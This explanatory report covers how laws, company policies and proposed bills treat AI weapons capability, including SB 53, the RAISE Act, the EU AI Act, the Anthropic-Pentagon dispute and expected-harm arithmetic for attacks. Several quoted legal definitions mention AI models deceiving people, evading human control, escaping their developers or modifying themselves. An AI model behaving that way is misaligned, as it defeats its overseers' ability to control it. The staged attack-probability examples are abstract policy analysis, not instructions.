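# Weapons capability as a ground for regulating AI, and international agreements against its military misuse

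## What does it mean to regulate an AI system as a potential weapon?

Regulating an AI system as a potential weapon means placing duties on the people who build, release or use it because of what it could contribute to a weapon, whatever else it does. A chatbot may write software, help with homework and answer questions about virology. Under such rules, its skill at virology can be enough to require the developer to test it, restrict it or hold it back, even if almost no users ask about viruses. Armed forces want AI for intelligence analysis, operational planning and, in some cases, weapons that pick and attack targets without further human orders. This raises a separate problem, because governments can regulate companies and individuals through their own laws but have to negotiate limits on one another's armed forces.

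### Basic terms

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon. The grouping dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission listed these four kinds and added any future weapon of comparable destructive effect, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990). Officials often shorten the list to CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. An AI model destroys nothing by itself, so it does not fit the 1948 definition and is more like a supplier or a skilled adviser.

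Whether something is a weapon depends partly on intention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an expert review of AI risks, defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases to cause disease, death or incapacitation. By this definition, a microbe used in a vaccine laboratory is not a weapon, though the same microbe could be made into one. Most of the AI in question is similarly dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. In one early demonstration described in the report, researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic.

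Two types of AI model come up repeatedly. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It loses that label as newer models surpass it, but it can still provide the same information about pathogens. A biological design tool is a specialised model that learns from biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a familiar example. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), language models mainly lower information barriers, while biological design tools are relevant to designing the biological agent itself. This distinction has begun to blur because general-purpose AI agents can now run specialised tools for users who type requests in plain English.

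Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Anyone can then download, run and modify these open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish them from fully open-source models, since most open-weight releases leave out the training data and pipeline. They also note that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release. Users can remove the model's safeguards by further training, and the developer can't monitor what they do or fix every copy. Tse and colleagues still see large benefits, including outside scrutiny and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machines. They add that the largest open models need so much hardware and expertise that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

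Uplift is how much AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers measure it by giving one group access to a model and another group a baseline, often the internet alone, and comparing how well the two perform. For legal and safety reasons, they usually set a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. The result can depend on the baseline. If a new model gives the same help as one that is already free to download, its uplift over a search engine may be large, but its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, is close to zero. A rule that refers to "uplift" without naming a baseline therefore leaves unclear whether it covers such a model.

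### Making a weapon and operating one

AI can help someone design or make a weapon by explaining a procedure, finding the fault in a failed experiment or proposing a molecule. The user must still obtain materials, do the physical work and avoid detection before any harm occurs. The danger here comes from a system that works well for a person with hostile aims.

AI can also help operate an existing weapon by identifying targets, advising on whether to launch, or carrying out an attack. In these uses, a malfunction can kill people nobody meant to harm, for example if a targeting system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The standard chatbot safeguard, refusing dangerous questions, does little to prevent such errors. The remedies are reliability testing and some form of human control over the decision to attack.

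A single model may raise both concerns. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make CBRN weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that US defence agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. These tasks neither make nor fire weapons, but each can affect how an army fights. The distinction between making and operating weapons works for clear cases, but many uses fall in between.

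### Novices, expert teams and states

Who uses the system matters as much as what it does. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts possible attackers into five levels. The lowest is one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree, a basic home set-up, and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. The highest is a world-class team with the best facilities, probably the backing of a state, and a budget that may reach $10 billion. Most regulatory questions require distinguishing only between novices, teams of experts, and states.

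In law, states differ from non-state groups because they make the rules. A state can license its own scientists, classify their work and keep inspectors out. Spending alone does not separate the two. By the estimates that Righetti collects, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, while South Africa spent $30 million on its biological programme, Iraq $80 million and the Soviet Union some $35 billion.

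AI may also spread skills that experts already have to many people who lack them, or extend what the most skilled can do. Righetti studied lone attackers partly because they are among the least capable today, which leaves AI the most room to change their prospects. He treats his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities once confined to state programmes are increasingly available to new actors, partly because of AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it remains in dispute whether AI mainly helps novices or people with training.

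Each pairing of an actor with a way of using AI calls for its own kind of rule.

| Actor | AI helps to make a weapon | AI helps to operate a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Duties on developers to add safeguards and limit release | Criminal law, and limits on the sale of armed drones and their software |
| Expert team | Vetted access to specialised tools, and screening of orders for materials | Export controls, and sanctions on those who supply armed groups |
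| State | Treaties that ban the weapon itself, with ways to check compliance | Agreements on human control of targeting and launch |

A rule that works against one kind of user can be useless against another. A chatbot that refuses to coach a beginner does nothing to stop a government that has trained its own model. Refusal is also a clumsy way to handle experts, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may ask the same question. It makes more sense to check who is asking. Some measures work against more than one kind of user. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may stop both a novice and a trained biologist. Open weights make safeguards against novices hard to maintain, because a novice can download a copy of the model without them.

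### What sets a rule in motion

Governments do not want to impose weapons rules on all software, so they need a regulatory trigger, which is a fact about an AI system that, once established, activates a duty set by law or by a promise. For example, a company might promise to add safeguards before release if a model passes a certain test. The fact may concern the computation used to develop the model, what the model can do, or the harm it would probably cause.

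A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, and an auditor can check it without knowing any biology. It is a rough guide to capability, since more computation has tended to produce more capable models. But better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and a small model can learn by imitating a larger one. A specialised biological tool may also deserve attention even if it is trained with far less computation than a frontier chatbot.

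A capability threshold is based on what the system can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. This is much closer to the concern, but someone has to test for the capability, and the tests may be hard to design or dangerous to run. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs that call for stronger protection. They argue that developers should set the point of concern lower for open-weight models, because release removes most of the protection a company could otherwise add later.

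Expected harm goes a step further and asks what the capability would lead to in the world. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each route to an attack as follows:

*Expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

The relevant quantity is how much AI changes the expected harm. As an invented example, suppose that ten groups attempt an attack each year, each with a one in ten thousand chance of success, and that a success would kill 100,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. A model that doubles the chance of success adds another 100. If it also leads ten more groups to try, it adds 300 in total. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher than 1 for open weights. The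 same capability can therefore be under a limit if only a vetted laboratory can use it, but over the limit if anyone can download the model.

Estimating the risk in real cases takes far more guesswork. Righetti considered a future AI system that would let a further 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering synthesise viruses as complex as influenza, and help them plan an attack. He estimated that, without new countermeasures, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90 per cent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 0.6 per cent. The central estimates are fairly close, but they are too uncertain to support a legal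 duty that depends on the exact number.

Different triggers can give different results for the same model. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on whether it adds expected harm at severe scale, so a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. In general, the closer a trigger comes to the harm people care about, the harder it is to measure.

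### Whom a rule can bind

A national law can bind companies and individuals because the state has courts and inspectors to enforce it, and can fine a firm or bar its product from the market. A parliament can also restrict its own army, but not another country's, and a government that expects its rivals to press ahead has little reason to restrict itself alone. Only an agreement among states can bind several armies at once, because each state gives something up in return for the others doing so. The Biological Weapons Convention, in which states renounced biological weapons, rests on this kind of bargain.

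Civilian rules on AI often do not cover the armed forces. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely. Company promises are similarly limited. Anterola and colleagues read the highest biological thresholds published by Anthropic and OpenAI as not covering state weapons programmes. Stricter domestic law could therefore hinder terrorists without affecting a hostile government's weapons programme.

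### What counts as military misuse

People who want to prevent the "military misuse" of AI mean different things by the term. Some mean an army using AI to break existing law, for instance by deliberately attacking civilians. Others would rule out whole classes of use, such as autonomous attack, even where no law forbids them.

A dispute in the United States in 2026 brought the two views into conflict. Amodei wrote in February that the Department of War, as the US government now calls its defence department, would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Fortune (2026) also reported that the Pentagon wanted unfettered use in all legal scenarios, while the company held to its "red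 lines". After the talks failed, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic.

Amodei's refusal was narrow. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He objected that current frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight does not exist yet, both of which could change. He also argued that some surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. This is a weakness in the standard of lawful use, since a new practice can remain lawful simply because no legislature has considered it. Defenders of the standard can reply that elected governments and courts, not suppliers, should decide what an army may do. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department.

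The courts have split over the consequences. In September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge said that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address. An August ruling against the government in a related case remained in force. These cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and do not settle what counts as misuse. Diplomats face the same ambiguity, because a state that takes misuse to mean unlawful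 use can sign a pledge against it without accepting any limits beyond existing law.

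## Which laws and company rules already react to weapons capability?

The laws in force apply to companies that build general-purpose models and do not cover armed forces. Most apply to a model based on how much computation its developer used to train it. The developer then has to assess and describe the model's dangers, including its usefulness for weapons. Companies' own safety policies set safeguards according to what a model can do. In 2023 the United States government tried to use both computation and capability as criteria, in an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months.

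### Two American rules that no longer apply

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, centred on the "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The definition applied regardless of safeguards, so a chatbot that refused every question about pathogens still qualified if it had the underlying knowledge. This made sense because refusals can fail.

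Officials could not apply this definition to a model that nobody had tested yet, so the order set a provisional compute threshold for reporting, to last until the Commerce Department chose a better one. The threshold was 10^26 operations for models in general. It was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so that it would cover biological design tools. California and New York later copied the general threshold but not the biological one.

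A company above either line had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. It did not need permission to train or release anything. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

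In the last week of Biden's term, the Commerce Department had also put model weights under export control for the first time, as part of a framework that mainly concerned advanced chips. A company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most of the world, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies. The department argued that such models could make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. The rule left out open weights because American export law does not cover published information, so a company could post its weights for anyone to download without a licence.

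Violating export controls can carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison, a far harsher penalty than the one used to enforce Biden's order. No company ever faced that penalty over model weights, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before firms had to comply, that it would rescind the export rule on model weights and not enforce it.

### California's SB 53

State law still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed its much narrower successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The law has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the count includes later modifications as well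 as the original training run. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the bill covers weapons through its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given "expert-level assistance" in the creation or release of a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

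"Expert-level" is a relatively high standard, as Gluck observes, and a model that only repeats what students learn in their first year would probably not meet it. The law also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside foundation models. A model's answer therefore does not count if a textbook describes the same method, but a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival chatbot would have given it too.

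SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so danger from the Pentagon's lawful use of a frontier model does not count, however many people it threatens. Biological design tools mostly fall outside the law because it covers only models that are "designed for generality of output" and exceed the compute threshold. A tool that only designs proteins is unlikely to meet either condition.

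A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers publish a simpler report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the approach "very light-touch" because the law sets no standard that the disclosures must meet. Gluck adds that the law does not explicitly require any specific test.

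Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes. If a chatbot coaches someone through most of the steps to build a biological weapon, but police arrest that person before anyone is hurt, the developer apparently has nothing to report under that heading. Legislators narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm while the bill was in progress.

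In other concessions to its opponents, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The state attorney general can seek the penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework. This last ground gives a company's voluntary promises some legal force, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

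### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. According to Gluck's comparison, the two laws now have the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities.

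New York's RAISE Act requires faster reporting than California's law. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Both states set a 24-hour limit for imminent danger. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and disclose their owners, or pay $1,000 a day. New York regulators can write further rules, whereas California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no protection for employees who report dangers.

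### The EU AI Act

The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, but may argue that its model is not as capable as the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The EU therefore treats computation as evidence of capability, whereas California and New York use computation alone to decide which models qualify.

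Once a model has this status, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties go further than California's because they require the developer to reduce the risk as well as describe it. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, lists lower barriers to developing CBRN weapons as an example of systemic risk. The Act's operative articles on these models do not mention weapons.

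A code of practice published in July 2025 details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Those who sign its chapter on safety and security must always examine four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For CBRN weapons, they ask whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do. Developers then define levels of risk, mainly by capability, and decide before release whether the model's level is acceptable. If it is not, they must add safeguards, or else withhold or withdraw the model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

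The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

| Law | What sets it off | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Training with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports, and report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
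| RAISE Act, New York (from 2027) | The same lines, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration of owners | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act, European Union | Capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

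### What the companies have promised

The leading American developers set their own thresholds before any of these laws applied. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each specifies a level of weapons capability and the precautions that apply at that level. The table paraphrases version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from 2026, and the 2025 versions of the other two.

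| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | The model can significantly help teams with expert support to make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention |
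| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: the model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

A model could cross one company's lower threshold without crossing another's, even though the thresholds look similar. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, so better free models elsewhere do not raise the baseline. Google DeepMind considers how much expected harm the model adds, as it does for cyberattacks. Its threshold covers all four CBRN categories, whereas the other two companies' thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological risks in the same way until 2025, when it moved them to a list of subjects for further research.

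All three policies require safeguards once a model crosses the lower threshold. OpenAI says it will not release a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. It reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. At Google DeepMind, managers must approve a written case that the risk is acceptable before a general release.

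Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put the required protection in place. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, in version 3 of its policy. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Competition thus affects the thresholds in both companies' policies. If every developer waits for the others to act, a threshold they all accept can fail to stop any of them.

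Anthropic was the first to act on its threshold, releasing Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web, as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way in August. That month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN uplift, which it sets below the threshold, and added safeguards. Each company acted because it suspected dangerous capability, not because it had confirmed it. Whether tests can establish that a model has crossed a threshold is a separate question.

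All these models went on sale, and most users would have noticed little change. Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also tightened its security against theft of the model weights. OpenAI monitored conversations about biology and could ban accounts or, in extreme cases, inform the police. These measures burden biologists most, so both companies allow exceptions for vetted users.

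### The White House accord

The companies have also made promises to the federal government. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text is less ambitious than the name suggests, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

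*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its frontier models during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members should oversee everyone involved. The accord covers every frontier model the companies train or deploy, but by Mascellino's account it sets no level of biological or chemical capability at which a company must hold a model back.

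The accord carries no penalty for violations. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. The accord does state, however, that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, which remains nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews follow in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have agreed on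 the standards. Until they do, an auditor can judge whether a company's biological safeguards work as designed, but has no shared standard for judging whether the design is good enough.

### Bills before Congress

No federal law requires developers to evaluate risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* points out. The advocacy group's proposal, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before the use or deployment of systems that could enable cyberattacks or help build chemical and biological weapons. It would ban the most dangerous systems. Two other texts that reached Congress in the autumn of 2026 also use weapons capability as a trigger, but with very different consequences.

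Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. According to Stan (2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*), it would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The European threshold is also 10^25 operations, but crossing it leads to testing and safeguards instead of a pause.

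The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would also cover systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". One such characteristic is the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Others include deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill, counts six. Any one of them would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even if the system were not superintelligent and had not hurt anyone.

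Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use. It cites the sponsors' own statement that current systems can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, both of which are listed traits. The companies' thresholds provide similar evidence for the weapons trait, since Anthropic and OpenAI have sold models that they treat as possibly able to help a novice make a biological weapon. They can take that precaution without admitting that the models have the capability, and a court would want proof that they do. Still, if "uplift" has no minimum size or stated baseline, a prosecutor might only need to show that a model helps slightly more than a search engine.

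This vagueness matters because the penalties are severe. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to existing punishments for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, criminal liability covers reckless as well as intentional violations. A developer who knew that a model might offer weapons uplift and carried on without checking could be at risk of prosecution. The bill has not become law. In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill", which might attract Republican votes, against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. A bill confined to that subject would not cover the weapons trait.

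Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government stop the release or use of a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a cyberattack, a model that evades its developer's controls, or the creation or release of a biological weapon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53 but covers fewer weapons. Expert-level help with a nerve agent or a radiological device counts towards catastrophic risk under SB 53 but is not among the bill's grounds for blocking a model.

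The word "imminent" narrows the test further. Weapons capability is a standing danger, because a model may be able to help thousands of people even when nobody knows of a plot. A government that has to show imminence may therefore struggle to act on test results alone, although the draft relies on them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically assess developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

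Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and wrote that the draft arguably makes a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The draft would create a new power to block models, but it could still have this effect because it would override some state AI laws, and because a narrow power set out in a statute can suggest that the government has no broader one. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", and the company later promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

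### Disclosure, safeguards or prohibition

The American laws in force require disclosures from developers whose models exceed a compute threshold. A developer in California that finds its model can give expert-level help with a nerve agent must summarise that finding and explain what it does about such risks. The state can penalise the developer for not applying safeguards its framework promises, but the law requires few safeguards beyond those. When a framework promises little, pressure to do more has to come from people who read the disclosures, such as customers, journalists and legislators.

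The EU AI Act requires safeguards, and so do the companies' own policies once a model reaches their lower thresholds. The European duty is firmer because a regulator can judge whether the developer has done enough, and a company cannot escape it by rewriting its own policy. The code of practice also allows release only if the remaining risk is acceptable, though the developer judges this first.

No law in force in California, New York or the European Union automatically prohibits a model because it could help someone make a weapon. The nearest equivalent is the European Commission's power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model if it finds this necessary, so it could ban a particular model whose weapons capability is dangerous enough. Among the company policies, OpenAI's includes a promise to halt development at the Critical level, but OpenAI can amend that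 promise.

American legislatures have come closer to a general prohibition than the present laws suggest. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, which included mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. Newsom vetoed the California bill, and Hochul's amendments replaced New York's ban with duties to publish and report. Both bans applied only if the risk was "unreasonable", so a developer could have released a capable model with good safeguards. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban the capability itself, which raises the question of whether usefulness for weapons can justify a ban at all.

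## How could a regulator tell that a system has crossed the line?

A ban, a licence or a duty to add safeguards works only if someone can determine whether a model has reached the level the rule describes. Regulators can already measure the computation used to build a model. They can also partly test how useful it is for weapons, although the results depend heavily on how testers design the tests. They cannot yet calculate with any confidence how much harm a model's biological capabilities would cause.

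### What each trigger catches and misses

A compute threshold applies even to a model that nobody has tested or that a company is still planning. In biology, its main weakness is that it misses small specialised models, unless the rules set a separate, lower threshold for them, as Biden's order did. *Risky Business*, an article from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, criticises early risk assessments for overlooking what makes biological design tools different.

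A count of training operations also misses later improvements, which users can make by giving a finished model better tools or more time to work. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which models try to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With no change to the models' training, performance improved by up to 59 per cent when testers raised the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The gains showed no sign of levelling off. California's count includes further training but not the computation used to run a model.

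Capability tests can address both problems. A tester can examine a small protein model as well as a large chatbot, and can give the model extra tools before starting. But the tester has to choose the right tasks and set the token budget in advance. A model that always fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so the threshold is uncertain unless the rule specifies the budget. A capability test also doesn't measure how many people would misuse the model.

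Expected harm does take account of this, along with who has access, but estimating it requires many assumptions. The results are rough even for cyberattacks, which have decades of incident records. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a leading model of April 2026 would add about $68 billion a year in harm. This figure rises and falls with their estimate of existing cybercrime losses, which is $500 billion a year with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose many of the other values themselves and present the calculation as an illustration.

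A regulator could use the amount of computation to identify which large developers must run tests, and capability tests to identify which models need safeguards. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to decide where to set a capability threshold, but do not propose it as a rule for approving releases.

### Multiplying the stages of an attack

AI could affect all three factors in expected harm: attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. Anterola and colleagues concentrate on the chance of success because capability affects it most directly. A biological attack has several stages, and failure at any of them ends the attempt, so the chance of success is a product:

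*Chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ*

Each p is the chance that a team completes one stage, given that it has completed all the earlier ones. The chances are conditional because a team skilled enough to finish one piece of laboratory work is more likely to manage the next.

The following example has four stages. All its numbers are invented.

| | Planning | Supplies | Laboratory work | Delivery | Overall chance |
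|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| AI doubles the chance at planning only | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| AI doubles the chance at every stage | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 |

Without AI, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Perfect help with planning raises this to two in a thousand, but no higher, because planning then always succeeds. Help at every stage raises it to 16 in a thousand. Doubling the chance of success at delivery alone would have the same effect as doubling it at planning, but delivery has much more room to improve. Help with information therefore changes little until the practical stages also become easier. Even so, a doubling could justify precautions if a successful attack would kill enough people.

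The simple product can also be too reassuring, because some stages offer several routes and an attacker needs only one of them to work. If the routes succeed or fail independently and the attacker can try them all, the chance of completing the stage is:

*Chance of completing the stage = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)*

Each r is the chance that one route works. Suppose the attacker in the example has three ways to obtain supplies, each with a 0.1 chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the chance that at least one works is 0.271. The overall chance without AI then rises from 0.001 to about 0.0027. An attacker who has time or money for only one route would not get this benefit.

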